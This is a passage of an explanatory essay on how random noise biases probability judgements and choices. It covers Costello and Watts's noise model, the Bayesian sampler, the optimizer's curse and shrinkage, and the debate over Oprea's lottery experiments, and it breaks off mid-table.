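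A first doubt about an estimate can still matter, especially if the estimate is very small. Suppose that the 10⁻³ chance of a mistake in the safety report was only a best guess, and that 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻² were just as plausible. The average of the three is 0.0037, so the probability of disaster in the original example rises from about 10⁻⁶ to about 3.7 × 10⁻⁶. It rises because an estimate that is ten times too low understates the risk by far more than one that is ten times too high overstates it. Once the reader has taken that average, remembering that the 10⁻³ was a guess gives her no reason to change her estimate again.

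## What random noise does to probability judgements

A record of past totals shows the woman with the column of figures how often she goes wrong, but not whether her mistakes tend to make her answers too high or too low. Even random slips can bias judgements of probability, so that the answers don't scatter evenly around the right one and the average of many attempts is wrong. Costello and Watts (2014), in *Surprisingly Rational*, show that someone who follows probability theory but makes random slips when consulting her memory will be biased in a predictable way.

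Costello and Watts argue that random noise would produce several of the errors people make when they judge probabilities, even in a reasoner who used probability theory. They were arguing against the view, which Tversky and Kahneman made popular, that people do not use probability theory for these judgements and instead rely on heuristics, which are rules of thumb that often give sensible answers but sometimes lead to severe errors.

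### How random slips become a bias

Suppose that a woman judges how likely it is to rain on a random day by going through the days she remembers and counting the wet ones. Each memory carries a mark for rain or no rain, and she misreads any mark with probability d, whichever it is. Let p be the proportion of wet days in her memory, which is the answer she would give if she never misread. She correctly counts a share 1 − d of the wet days and wrongly counts a share d of the dry ones, so her expected judgement is

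(1 − d)p + d(1 − p) = (1 − 2d)p + d

If d is 0.1, she will on average report a true 0.90 as 0.82 and a true 0.05 as 0.14. She is equally likely to misread any given day, wet or dry, but she has more chances to misread the more common kind, so the two kinds of error balance only when p is 0.5. If 90 out of 100 days were wet, she will on average misread 9 wet days as dry and 1 dry day as wet, and so count 82 wet days.

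Neither averaging repeated attempts nor having more memories brings her judgements closer to 0.90. The average settles on 0.82. The variance of her judgements is d(1 − d)/m, where m is the number of memories, so more memories only make her more consistent.

If she knew d, she could undo the bias by subtracting d from her judgement and dividing the result by 1 − 2d, which turns 0.82 back into 0.90. This correction moves her judgement away from 0.5, whereas Aisha and Anton had to move theirs towards it.

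### The errors that the model explains

Psychologists have long known that people's probability judgements tend to avoid the extremes, a pattern they call conservatism. This follows from the formula, because the expected judgement differs from p by d(1 − 2p), which is 0 at p = 0.5 and grows in size towards either end of the scale.

People also tend to give the parts of an event a higher total probability than the whole. Suppose four mutually exclusive events each have a probability of 0.1. With d at 0.1, the woman will on average put the probability of each at 0.18, for a total of 0.72, but she will put the probability that any of the four happens at 0.42. For n events, the average excess is (n − 1)d. For an event and its opposite, the two errors cancel and her judgements add up to 1 on average, as people's usually do. Tversky and Koehler attributed the excess to the attention people pay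 to each part, and needed a separate heuristic to explain this exception.

In the best-known error, the conjunction fallacy, people judge "A and B" to be more probable than A alone. Tversky and Kahneman told participants about Linda, a bright, outspoken philosophy graduate who had been active against discrimination. In some versions of the experiment, more than 80% of participants ranked "Linda is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "Linda is a bank teller".

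In the noise model, the woman judges a conjunction as she judges any other event, by going through her memories afresh and counting those marked with both. Suppose she remembers 100 women like Linda, of whom 5 are bank tellers and 4 are feminist bank tellers. With d at 0.1, her judgements will average 0.14 for bank tellers and 0.132 for feminist bank tellers. Each judgement has a standard deviation of 0.03, so she will rate feminist bank tellers as more probable in about 38% of attempts. If 50 of the women were bank tellers and 30 were feminist bank tellers, she would almost never make this error.

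The error should therefore be most common when A is improbable, B is probable, and the probability of A given B is about as high as it can be. Costello and Watts point out that experiments have found this pattern. The same reasoning explains why people sometimes judge "A or B" to be less probable than B.

### Where the noise cancels

According to probability theory,

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

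Misreading changes all four judgements, but the total should still average 0. Each judgement is the true value multiplied by 1 − 2d, plus d. The two added terms contribute 2d and the two subtracted terms take it away again, while the scaled true values still sum to 0. For example, with d at 0.1:

| Event | True probability | Expected judgement |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.58 |
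| A and B | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| A or B | 0.70 | 0.66 |

All four judgements are biased, but the first two add up to 0.92 and so do the last two. Some other sums that should equal 0 have one more added term than subtracted terms, such as P(A and not B) + P(A and B) − P(A), and their expected total is d. With two more added terms than subtracted terms, the expected total is 2d.

Costello and Watts first tested this on data from one of Costello's earlier experiments. Eighty-three people had judged the weather in Ireland on a scale from 0 to 100, using 12 pairs of events such as "cloudy" and "cold". About half of them gave probabilities, and the others estimated on how many days out of 100 each event would occur. They committed the conjunction fallacy in 49% of cases and the corresponding error for "or" in 51%. Yet the sum that should be 0 averaged 0.66 points, and it was no further from 0 for people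 who made many such errors than for people who made few.

They then ran a new experiment with 68 students at University College Dublin and excluded two who gave the same answer to nearly every question. The other 66 judged nine pairs of weather events, including combinations such as "cold and not windy".

| Sum | Predicted average | Observed average |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) | 0 | −3.90 |
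| P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(B) − P(A and not B) | 0 | 3.82 |
| P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) | d | 25.37 |
| P(B) + P(A and not B) − P(A or B) | d | 22.51 |
| P(A and not B) + P(A and B) − P(A) | d | 26.50 |
| P(B and not A) + P(A and B) − P(B) | d | 26.23 |
| P(A and not B) + P(B and not A) + P(A and B) − P(A or B) | 2d | 48.74 |
| P(A and not B) + P(B and not A) + 2P(A and B) − P(A) − P(B) | 2d | 52.72 |

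The four sums that should equal d are all close to 0.25, which would mean that the students misread a quarter of their memories. The rest of the evidence is weaker than it looks. Costello and Watts report that the first two sums together averaged −0.01, but one was above 0 and the other below, each by more than three standard errors if the 594 values behind it are independent. The last sum in the table always equals the fifth plus the sixth, so it had to be about twice d once those two were about d. The published figures are also inconsistent. The second sum always equals the sixth minus the fifth, but its published average is 3.82 and the difference between their averages is −0.27, so at least one of the three averages must be wrong.

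### Whether only probability theory could produce the cancellation

A rival model that Costello and Watts discuss seems to make the errors cancel without being a version of probability theory, which they argue no heuristic could do. In this model, proposed by Nilsson, Juslin and colleagues, people judge "A and B" by averaging the probabilities of A and B with more weight on the lower one, and judge "A or B" by averaging them with more weight on the higher one.

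An average of 0 doesn't show that people are following probability theory. Suppose that the weights are 2/3 and 1/3, and that A and B have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.6. Then "A and B" gets 0.4 and "A or B" gets 0.5. These add up to 0.9, as 0.3 and 0.6 do, so the sum that should be 0 is 0. It is 0 for every pair of events if the two sets of weights mirror each other. But "A and B" gets a higher probability than A, which violates probability theory.

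The averaging model has a different weakness. It predicts the conjunction fallacy for almost every pair of events, but people hardly ever commit it for some pairs. Nilsson and colleagues therefore added noise, which sometimes pushes the estimate for "A and B" back below the estimate for A. Their model thus predicts that noisier people commit the fallacy less often, while Costello and Watts predict that they commit it more often. The Dublin students whose answers implied a higher d did commit it more often, with a correlation of 0.57. This favours Costello and Watts's model, but less than it seems to, because they estimated each student's d partly from the same judgements of "A and B" that determine whether she commits the fallacy. Anyone who overrated conjunctions for any reason would tend to have both a higher estimated d and a higher rate of the fallacy.

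### A correction for small samples

In *The Bayesian Sampler*, Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020) explain similar data without assuming any misreading. In their model, people estimate a probability by recalling or imagining a few cases. In their example, someone judging the chance of knocking down a coconut with a ball at a fairground can recall only one throw, which succeeded. It would be rash to conclude that every throw will succeed. A Bayesian would start from a prior, an opinion about which probabilities are likely before considering any cases, and update it on the sample.

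For a simple family of priors, this is the same as adding an imaginary count β to each of the two possible results. If S of her N cases are successes, her judgement is

(S + β) / (N + 2β)

With β = 1, which treats all probabilities as equally likely beforehand, one success in one throw gives 2/3. When the true probability is p, the expected judgement is

(N × p + β) / (N + 2β)

This is the noise model's formula with d = β/(N + 2β). Someone who draws eight samples with β = 1 reports 0.90 as 0.82 and 0.05 as 0.14 on average, as does someone who misreads a tenth of her memories.

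In this model, the bias shrinks judgements towards a prior expectation, which makes them more accurate. Suppose all probabilities between 0 and 1 are equally common. A person who draws two samples and reports the raw proportion has an average squared error of 0.083. Adding 1 to each count before calculating the proportion halves this error.

The two models therefore lead to conflicting advice, and a person can't tell from her judgement alone which model applies. If her 0.8 comes from misreading a tenth of a long list of memories, she should raise it to about 0.88. If it comes from seven successes in eight samples, already adjusted for the small sample, she should leave it alone.

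Zhu and colleagues do not claim that the correction is the best possible one. People with a consistent set of priors would use different imaginary counts for simple events and conjunctions, and their average judgements would then be coherent, which is not what experiments find. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people use a single prior for everything because it is often unclear whether an event is simple. (Does a coconut that breaks when it lands still count as knocked off?)

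They also estimated a realistic prior from how often phrases such as "fair chance" occur in English, which gave β = 0.27. With that value, even a single sample would have the same effect as a d of only about 0.18. If the Dublin students drew the same number of samples for every question, they must have been correcting their judgements more than this prior justifies.

### Predictions that separate the two models

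The models differ over conditional judgements, such as the probability of icy weather given that it is frosty. In the noise model, the woman counts the days that she reads as both icy and frosty and divides by the number that she reads as frosty, so slips affect both counts. In the Bayesian sampler, she imagines only frosty days and corrects the result as she would for any other event. Consider the sum

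P(A | B) × P(B) + P(A | not-B) × P(not-B) − P(A)

which is 0 in probability theory. In the noise model its expected value is also 0, because the misread counts cancel. In the Bayesian sampler it is usually not 0 if A and B are strongly related. For example, if icy and frosty weather each have a probability of 0.1 and occur together with a probability of 0.08, it comes to about 0.05 when d is 0.1. For strongly related events that are very common, it should be negative.

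Zhu and colleagues asked 59 people at the University of Warwick about two pairs of strongly related weather descriptions, "icy" and "frosty", which are rare in England, and "normal" and "typical", which are common. Each person answered every question three times. The researchers calculated four sums of this kind for each pair. Seven of the eight averages differed reliably from 0, all in the direction that the sampler predicts. The sampler also best described the average answers of 40 participants, while the noise model best described those of 18.

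A second experiment, with 84 people, used weakly related pairs such as "cold" and "rainy". The sums were close to 0, as both models roughly predict. The sampler best fitted the average answers of 52 people, and the noise model best fitted those of the other 32. The experiment also included a strongly related pair, "warm" and "snowy", which could have provided another test, but Zhu and colleagues left it out of their analysis.

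These results concern how people judge conditional probabilities more than whether noise or a prior pulls their judgements towards the middle. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a noise model in which people imagined only frosty days and then miscounted them would make the same average predictions as their own model.

The spread of repeated answers is a more direct test. If the woman reads through all her memories each time, her answers vary equally at every level of probability, whereas the sampler's answers vary most for events with probabilities near 0.5. Misreading can also sometimes produce an answer of exactly 0 or 1, which the sampler never gives. When Zhu and colleagues fitted individual answers instead of averages, the sampler did better if they assumed that people draw at most 17 samples. When they allowed more, the two models did equally well in the first experiment, and the noise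 model fitted more people in the second. Many people round to the nearest 5 or 10, which makes the spread hard to interpret.

People may also differ in which kind of error they make. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) analyses how people combine a prior probability with new evidence, and separates "noisy Bayesians" from conservative participants. The noisy Bayesians' median answers were close to correct, but their individual answers varied widely. The conservative participants' answers were steadier but changed too little with the evidence. The conservative participants had the better chance of winning in the experiment, so their consistent bias reduced that chance less than the noisy Bayesians' unbiased noise did. The noisy Bayesians' errors don't fit the noise that Costello and Watts describe, which comes from misreading memories and would have moved the median too.

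### Conjunction errors that are too frequent

In the simple noise model, nobody should commit the conjunction fallacy more than half the time. Even if every bank teller in the woman's memory were a feminist, her judgements of "bank teller" and "feminist bank teller" would have the same average, and each would be equally likely to be the higher one. The rates of over 80% in the Linda problem are well above this limit.

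Costello and Watts first replied that Linda is a special case, designed to produce the error. When experimenters had people bet on the statements, or made clear that "bank teller" did not mean "bank teller and not a feminist", the fallacy rates were between 10% and 50%. But in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates* (Costello and Watts 2017), they accept that for some events people commit the fallacy at rates of 80% or more. They explain this by assuming that people misread conjunctions more often than simple events. Suppose the woman in the earlier example misreads "feminist bank teller" with probability 0.15 and "bank teller" with probability 0.1. Her average judgements become 0.178 and 0.14, and she now commits the fallacy about 76% of the time. The Bayesian sampler can produce the same effect if people draw fewer samples for conjunctions because conjunctions take longer to check.

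This is plausible, since there is more to misread in a conjunction, and people's answers about conjunctions do vary more. But it weakens the original evidence. If e is the extra probability of misreading "and" and "or", the sum that should be 0 now has an expected value of

2e × (P(A) + P(B) − 1)

The extra noise can explain deviations like those in the Dublin experiment, but it also removes the exact cancellation that made the simple model striking.

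Crupi and Tentori (2016), in *Noisy Probability Judgment, the Conjunction Fallacy, and Rationality*, doubt that noise explains the fallacy. They draw on a theory that people rate a conjunction highly when the evidence supports the added claim, even if that claim is not very probable. Suppose someone thinks that if Linda is a bank teller, she is more likely to own a winter coat than to be a feminist. Probability theory then requires "bank teller with a winter coat" to be more probable than "feminist bank teller", but people sometimes rank such pairs the other way round. The basic Bayesian sampler cannot explain this, because pulling all judgements towards 0.5 cannot reverse their order. According to Zhu and colleagues, Costello and Watts have shown that their own model can, with suitable values, because slips affect conditional judgements in a more complicated way. Zhu and colleagues also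 report evidence against the theory Crupi and Tentori draw on, since stronger support for the added claim went with fewer errors, not more.

Crupi and Tentori add that even if noise is the cause, the resulting judgements are still systematically biased, so it is not clear in what sense they are "surprisingly rational". This seems right, because a sound method applied to faulty readings is still a faulty computation, and the method's soundness doesn't help the person who relies on the answer.

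Another difficulty comes from an experiment in which Nilsson and colleagues asked people every question twice. Averaging each person's two answers should have removed some of the noise, but it made conjunction errors more common. Costello and Watts attribute this to rounding. The experiment recorded answers in steps of 10%, so single answers about A and about "A and B" were often equal, which does not count as an error. Averages were equal less often. In a simulation of 1,000 participants with rounded answers, averaging raised the error rate from 16% to 19%.

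This kind of noise does not explain other biases. Among the biases that Costello and Watts say their model does not address is base-rate neglect, the mistake John would have made about his blood test. People also give different answers about "a lawyer" and "a tax, corporate, patent or other type of lawyer", depending on how common the listed types are. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to where people start searching for examples, which can bias the sample before any misreading or correction.

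### Noisy machines

In *Noisy Reasoners*, Costello (2012) argued that random error in a system that follows the rules of probability produces systematic, directed biases. AI systems are subject to noise, so he expected those based on probability theory to show the same biases as people.

The size of these biases would depend on the error rate. In the 2014 model, the bias in a single judgement is never greater than the error rate d, so a computer that misread one record in a billion would be biased by at most one part in a billion. The prediction matters only for systems with much noisier components or methods.

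Later work has looked for similar errors in language models. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) reports parallels between language models' probability judgements and people's, and considers both the noise model and the Bayesian sampler as possible explanations. The Bayesian sampler predicts many of the same average judgements as the noise model without assuming that stored instances are misread, so these parallels do not show that language models misread them.

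## Choosing between options whose values are estimated with error

Someone who misreads her memories at random makes biased judgements of probability. Choosing between options by their estimated value raises a further problem, because even when the estimates are right on average, the estimate for the chosen option tends to be too high. A manager who funds the project with the highest estimated profit will tend to pick one whose profit she has overestimated, so it will tend to earn less than she expected.

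Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed how large this disappointment can be and suggested that it helps explain why executives distrust the analyses they commission. They proposed a Bayesian correction they called "disciplined skepticism".

### How unbiased estimates lead to disappointment

Suppose that the manager has three projects, and that each is truly worth 0. The true value here is the expected value that an analysis without errors would have given, so bad luck after the decision is a separate matter. Her estimates are independent and normally distributed around the true values, with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. But all three will be too low only one time in eight, so the highest is above 0 seven times in eight. In this example, which comes from Smith and Winkler, the highest estimate averages

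3 / (2√π) ≈ 0.85

The manager therefore expects 0.85 from the project she picks, and on average she gets 0. The more projects she compares, the larger the gap:

| Projects compared, all truly worth 0 | Average of the highest estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

The average disappointment is smaller when the projects' true values differ, because the best project can then have the highest estimate without a lucky error. For two projects whose true values differ by Δ, it is √2 × φ(Δ/√2), where φ is the standard normal density. It falls from 0.56 when the projects are equally good to 0.44 when Δ is 1 and 0.21 when Δ is 2. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) withdrew the original paper's figures for this effect because the simulation contained an error, but the corrected figures show the same decline.

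If the manager must fund one of the three projects and her estimates are equally noisy, the project with the highest estimate is still her best choice. Her only mistake is in how much she expects from it. But suppose she could instead put the money into a safe investment worth 0.5. At least one of the three estimates will exceed 0.5 about two-thirds of the time, and she will then give up the safe investment for a project worth nothing.

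She can also go wrong when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose she has careful estimates of five projects, whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, and rough estimates of five more, whose errors have a standard deviation of 2. If all ten projects are truly worth 0, the highest careful estimate will average 0.58 and the highest rough one 2.33, so she will usually fund one of the projects she knows least about.

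### Shrinking the estimates

The repair is to treat each estimate as evidence about the true value and combine it with what one expected beforehand. Let V be the true value of an option. Before the analysis, V has a normal distribution with mean μ and variance τ², which is the prior. The estimate x equals V plus normal noise with mean 0 and variance σ². By Bayes' theorem, the probability density of V given x is proportional to

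exp( −(V − μ)² / 2τ² ) × exp( −(x − V)² / 2σ² )

The product is another normal curve, and its mean is the value of V at which it peaks. Setting the derivative of the exponent to zero gives

(V − μ) / τ² = (x − V) / σ²

and solving for V gives

posterior mean = μ + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (x − μ)

This adjustment is called shrinkage. It moves a noisy estimate toward a prior expectation, and moves it further the noisier the estimate is. The fraction in brackets is 1 when there is no noise, which leaves the estimate unchanged, and falls toward 0 as the noise grows, until the estimate has little effect on the result.

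Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The manager estimates one project at 5, with an error standard deviation of 2, and another at 2, with an error standard deviation of 0.5. The first estimate shrinks to 5 × 1/(1 + 4), or 1.0. The second shrinks to 2 × 1/(1 + 0.25), or 1.6. She should choose the second project, although its raw estimate is less than half as high.

Shrinkage removes the disappointment as well as correcting the ranking. Each posterior mean is the average true value of options with that estimate. The manager's choice depends only on the estimates, so once she has accounted for them, she learns nothing more from which option came out on top. For example, suppose three projects have true values drawn from this prior and every estimate has a noise of 1. The highest raw estimate will average 1.20, but the project behind it will be worth only 0.60 on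 average. Shrinkage halves every estimate in this case, so the value the manager expects from her chosen project will also average 0.60.

The correction works on average over the prior, but not necessarily for every batch of projects. If all three projects happen to be worth exactly 0, as in the first example, the manager still expects 0.42 after halving the estimates. She would avoid disappointment only if she already knew that projects of this kind never differ in value, and then she would not need estimates.

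### Finding the prior and the noise

To use the formula, the manager needs three numbers besides the estimate: the prior's mean, its spread and the size of the noise. A mistake in any of them can change her choice. In the example with estimates of 5 and 2, each of the following changes puts the first project back on top:

| Assumption | First project (estimate 5) | Second project (estimate 2) |
|---|---|---|
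| As before | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| The noise in the first estimate is 1, not 2 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| The prior standard deviation is 2, not 1 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| The prior mean is 2, not 0 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

Sometimes she can learn the prior from the options themselves. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, as did a paper the blogger co-wrote that appeared a year after theirs. This kind of analysis treats the options as a sample from a larger population and uses their estimates to learn about that population. Suppose the estimates for 200 similar projects have a variance of 5, and the manager knows that each contains noise with a variance of 4. The true values must then have a variance of about 1. With only three projects, she could learn very little about the population from the estimates.

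To measure the noise, she could have two analysts value every project independently. The difference between their estimates will have twice the variance of the noise in a single estimate. This method misses any bias that the analysts share. If both rely on the same optimistic sales forecast, their estimates may agree closely and both be far too high.

She could also compare past estimates with results. But results depend partly on luck, so they will differ from the estimates by more than the noise alone. Companies also usually see results only for projects they funded, whose estimates were the most likely to be too high. If she subtracted the average shortfall on funded projects from every new estimate and then shrank the estimates too, she would correct for the same selection twice.

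### Estimates of enormous payoffs

With normal distributions and a fixed amount of noise, a higher estimate leads to a higher corrected value. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2, the corrected value is one-fifth of the estimate. An estimate of 1,000,000 would be corrected to 200,000, which is still higher than every ordinary option. But under these assumptions, estimates have a standard deviation of only about 2.2, so one of that size should never occur. If it does, the most likely explanation is that an assumption is wrong.

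The correct response depends on whether the noise or the true values have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. The noise has a heavy tail if, for example, 1% of estimates contain a blunder, such as a misplaced decimal point, that raises the standard deviation of the noise from 2 to 100. The true values have a heavy tail if there are no blunders but 1% of options belong to a special class whose true values have a standard deviation of 100.

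| Estimate | Corrected value, normal distributions | With 1% blunders | With 1% special options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 0.34 | 8.7 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 0.002 | 20.0 |

If only blunders are possible, an estimate of 20 implies a lower value than an estimate of 5, because the 20 almost certainly comes from a blunder and so gives almost no information about the option. If only special options are possible, the manager should accept the 20 nearly in full. If both are possible, each with a 1% chance, the corrected value is about 10.

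An estimate of 5 gives nearly the same result in every column, so experience with ordinary options will not show which column applies. The evidence has to come from rare cases, for example from counting how often past claims of huge payoffs were mistaken. A reader of a safety report faces a similar difficulty in judging how likely a disaster is if the report is wrong.

Collecting more estimates does not always help. For some heavy-tailed error distributions, such as the Cauchy, the average of a thousand independent estimates is exactly as unreliable as a single estimate.

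### Whether people correct for their own noise

Economists have asked whether people shrink their valuations without being told to. Much of the evidence comes from lotteries. People will typically pay more than $2.50 for a 10% chance of $25 but less than $22.50 for a 90% chance of it. They will also typically pay more than $2.50 to avoid a 10% chance of losing $25 but less than $22.50 to avoid a 90% chance. Tversky and Kahneman called this the fourfold pattern of risk. In their prospect theory, it arises because people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones.

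Shrinkage would produce the same pattern. Suppose a woman values each lottery by its expected payment but knows her estimates are noisy, so she moves each one a fifth of the way toward the middle of the range, which is $12.50 for gains and −$12.50 for losses.

| Lottery | Expected payment | Average valuation after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of gaining $25 | $2.50 | $4.50 |
| 90% chance of gaining $25 | $22.50 | $20.50 |
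| 10% chance of losing $25 | −$2.50 | −$4.50 |
| 90% chance of losing $25 | −$22.50 | −$20.50 |

Mel Win Khaw, Ziang Li and Michael Woodford developed a theory of this kind, which they call cognitive imprecision. In their model, the mind represents sums of money with random error and corrects for the error in a Bayesian way. To see how this could look like a dislike of risk, suppose that the errors are in the logarithm of each sum and that k is the fraction from the shrinkage formula. A person who cares only about expected money will then be equally likely to choose a sure amount C or a chance p of winning X when

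X / C = (1/p)^(1/k)

A 50% chance of a prize would have to pay $20 to match a sure $10 if k were 1, but about $23.80 if k is 0.8. Shrinkage lowers her estimate of the larger prize more than her estimate of the smaller one, so she turns down gambles that are slightly favourable.

*Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) reviews this research and cites evidence, from Khaw and his colleagues among others, that links departures from expected value to inconsistent choices. It also describes a simpler explanation from Pavlo Blavatskyy, in which people make random errors but never value a lottery outside the range of its possible payments. Errors in valuing a lottery worth $2.50 can then lower the valuation only a little but raise it a lot.

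### Lotteries without the risk

If the fourfold pattern comes from the difficulty of valuing lotteries, it should persist when the payoff is certain. Oprea tested this with sets of 100 boxes. In one set, 90 boxes held $25 and 10 held nothing. As a lottery, the set paid the amount in one randomly chosen box. As a "deterministic mirror", it paid the total in all the boxes divided by 100, which is $22.50 for certain. A participant's attitude to risk gives her no reason to value the mirror at more or less than $22.50.

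The main experiment had 184 online participants. Each valued 12 lotteries and their 12 mirrors by choosing between each one and a series of sure amounts that rose in steps of $1. Whether the lotteries or the mirrors came first was random. Two of the 12 tasks measured loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains, and used a different list of choices. One participant in five received the payment from one of her choices.

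The fourfold pattern was 97% as strong with mirrors as with lotteries, and apparent loss aversion was 80% as strong. The median participant gave the same answer to both versions of every task. Participants who deviated more in the typical direction with lotteries also tended to do so with mirrors (correlation 0.62). Only 14% of participants showed the pattern with lotteries but not with mirrors.

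Oprea also found that the pattern was stronger in people who decided quickly, gave inconsistent answers to repeated questions or said they had probably not chosen well. Simplifying the arithmetic made little difference. With university students and stakes five times as high, the fourfold pattern was weaker in both versions, and it was 82% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries. He concludes that much of what economists took for attitudes to risk consists of mistakes people make when something is hard to value.

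Whether shrinkage would be a mistake here depends on what the participant could have done instead. Someone who values the 90-box mirror at $20.50 gives up money and could do better with a calculator. But if she has only a noisy impression of its value, $20.50 may be her best estimate. Oprea counts a valuation as a mistake even when it is the best a person can manage with limited time and attention.

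### Careful answers and careless ones

Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu reanalysed Oprea's data and attributed his results to a confusing experiment. Wu (2025) reports in *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper* that 75% of the participants got at least one comprehension question about the instructions wrong. Most of the other 25% valued the mirrors at their expected payment and the lotteries in line with prospect theory.

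Simonsohn reports on the blog Data Colada that 21% of participants in Oprea's studies valued a worse set of boxes above a better one, for example by offering more for a 10% chance of $25 than for a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier studies by other researchers. He argues that random answers alone can create the fourfold pattern. On a scale from $0 to $25, most possible answers are above $2.50 and most are below $22.50, so a participant who has stopped paying attention will overvalue the unlikely gain and undervalue the likely one. She will do this with both lotteries and mirrors, which would also explain the correlation between them.

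In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) answers that the questions taught participants the rules, as intended. Participants had to correct each error before going on, and the share who made errors about how mirrors pay fell by more than half over the course of the questions. Only 10% kept answering as if a mirror were a lottery. Oprea also objects to using medians. Among participants who made no errors, mean valuations of mirrors still followed the fourfold pattern, and their correlation with lottery valuations was about as strong as before.

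Comparing means with medians helps distinguish shrinkage by everyone from random answers by a few. If shrinkage moves everyone's valuation of the mirror of the 10% lottery from $2.50 to $4.50, the mean and median are both $4.50. If four people in five correctly answer $2.50 and the fifth picks a random amount between $0 and $25, the mean is again $4.50, but the median is $2.50. Banki and colleagues found medians at or near the expected payment among participants without errors, which fits the second case better.

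Oprea notes that about 75% of the deviations in this group were in the direction prospect theory predicts. But random answers between $0 and $25 would be above $2.50 in 90% of cases and above $6.25 in 75%, so carelessness could also explain that figure. His reply is more effective against the objection that participants mistook mirrors for lotteries. That mistake should have affected only the mirrors, but people who made more errors on the questions deviated more in both tasks.

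Oprea can accept that many answers were careless, because he regards low effort as part of his explanation. But he would then have to show that carelessness was also common in the earlier experiments behind prospect theory, and the rates of 21% and 3% suggest it was not. Participants in other experiments have also struggled with the mirrors. *New Comment on Oprea (2024)* (Sohn, 2025) reports that 55% of participants valued 90 boxes of $25 below 10 boxes of $25 when asked about mirrors, and that those who avoided this error gave values much closer to the expected payment.

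### Choices between two options

A direct choice between two options avoids part of this problem, because people who answer at random pick each option half the time. The first results conflict. Oprea cites an experiment by Ferdinand Vieider in which people chose between mirrors almost exactly as they chose between lotteries. Simonsohn describes one by Wu in which people treated the two very differently.

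Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) ran a larger series of experiments, with more than 4,000 participants, in *When Are Decisions Improvable?* People chose between a sure amount and a chance of $30. The sure amount was $1 above the lottery's expected payment in half of the tasks and $1 below it in the other half, so someone who cared only about expected money would choose it half the time. In the riskless version, a certain payment equal to the lottery's expected payment replaced the lottery.

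One of these experiments, with 1,200 people, followed Oprea's design closely. It used the same display for both versions, his comprehension questions and his corrective feedback.

| Participants | Chose the sure amount over a lottery | Chose it over the riskless version |
|---|---|---|
| Standard instructions | 78% | 60% |
| With a reminder that the riskless version involved no risk | 76% | 53% |
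| Some comprehension errors | 75% | 58% |
| No comprehension errors | 81% | 49% |

People who understood the task showed a strong bias toward the sure amount when there was risk, but none when there was no risk. This is good evidence that mistakes in riskless tasks do not explain their caution about real lotteries. It does not test the fourfold pattern, which is about how caution changes between small and large probabilities.

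It is also consistent with cognitive imprecision. Someone who works out that half of $30 is $15 has removed the noise from the riskless task, so she has none left to correct for. But she can't work out from that calculation how much a 50% chance of $30 is worth to her, so her valuation of the lottery may still be noisy. Oprea had similarly argued that telling people the expected payment would make mirrors easy to value but would help much less with lotteries.

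### How well people know their own noise

To shrink an estimate by the right amount, a person has to know how noisy it is. Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber measure something close to this, which they call cognitive uncertainty. *A Note on “When Are Decisions Improvable?”* (2026) defines it as people's uncertainty about which decision is best for them, given their own preferences and before they know the outcome. For example, Enke and Graeber admit that they cannot say exactly what sure amount they would accept in place of a 75% chance of $80.

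In Enke and Graeber's experiments, participants choose between a lottery and a sure payment, then state as a percentage how certain they are that they made their best decision. Their main finding is that less certain participants respond less to the facts of the problem, such as the probability of winning. Shrinkage would have this effect, since someone with noisier estimates should stay closer to her prior. However, careless participants might also be both unsure and unresponsive, so the finding does not establish that people are correcting for noise in their estimates.

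Bernheim and colleagues doubt that such statements measure uncertainty about the decision at all. They asked 349 people to rate possible reasons for their lack of confidence. Only 38% of the lottery choices examined had a top-rated reason implying that the person thought she might have chosen badly. The most popular reason was that she could not know what she would receive, which is true of any lottery, however well she has chosen.

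Enke and Graeber repeated the survey with 206 people and added a question for those who gave this reason. In 74% of the cases where it was the most important reason, participants said they meant that not knowing the payment made it hard to tell which option was best. The question had two possible answers, so random responses would have produced 50%. Enke and Graeber also looked at 948 problems from another large experiment, in which people faced each choice five times. The more a lottery's payments varied, the more often people contradicted themselves, with a correlation of 0.53. Risk itself therefore seems to make lotteries harder to value, and some of the uncertainty that Bernheim and colleagues set aside may be relevant.

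People may be wrong about their uncertainty even if they report it sincerely. Enke and Graeber say that the relation between reported uncertainty and bias differs widely between tasks, and that sometimes confident people are often wrong and very uncertain people are right. In those cases, a person who relied on her own sense of certainty would correct her estimates least where they most needed it. If her estimate of 5 had a noise of 2 but she believed the noise was 0.5, she would shrink it to 4.0 instead of 1.0 and choose that option over the one whose corrected value was 1.6.

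## Decisions when the act may differ from the choice

John's decision about his treatment can go wrong in two ways. He may choose treatment when waiting was better, or he may rightly choose to wait but tick the box for treatment by mistake. He gets the same treatment either way, but better reasoning about the disease would prevent only the first error. To guard against the second, he has to compare his options with allowance for slips in carrying them out.

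### How slips enter expected utility

If a person may choose act A and end up performing some other act B, the value of choosing A is an average over everything she may end up doing:

EU(choosing A) = Σ P(B is performed | A is chosen) × EU(B)

Suppose a nurse must choose between two drugs, and she measures 5% of doses wrongly.

| Drug | Value if measured correctly | Value if measured wrongly | Value of choosing it |
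|---|---|---|---|
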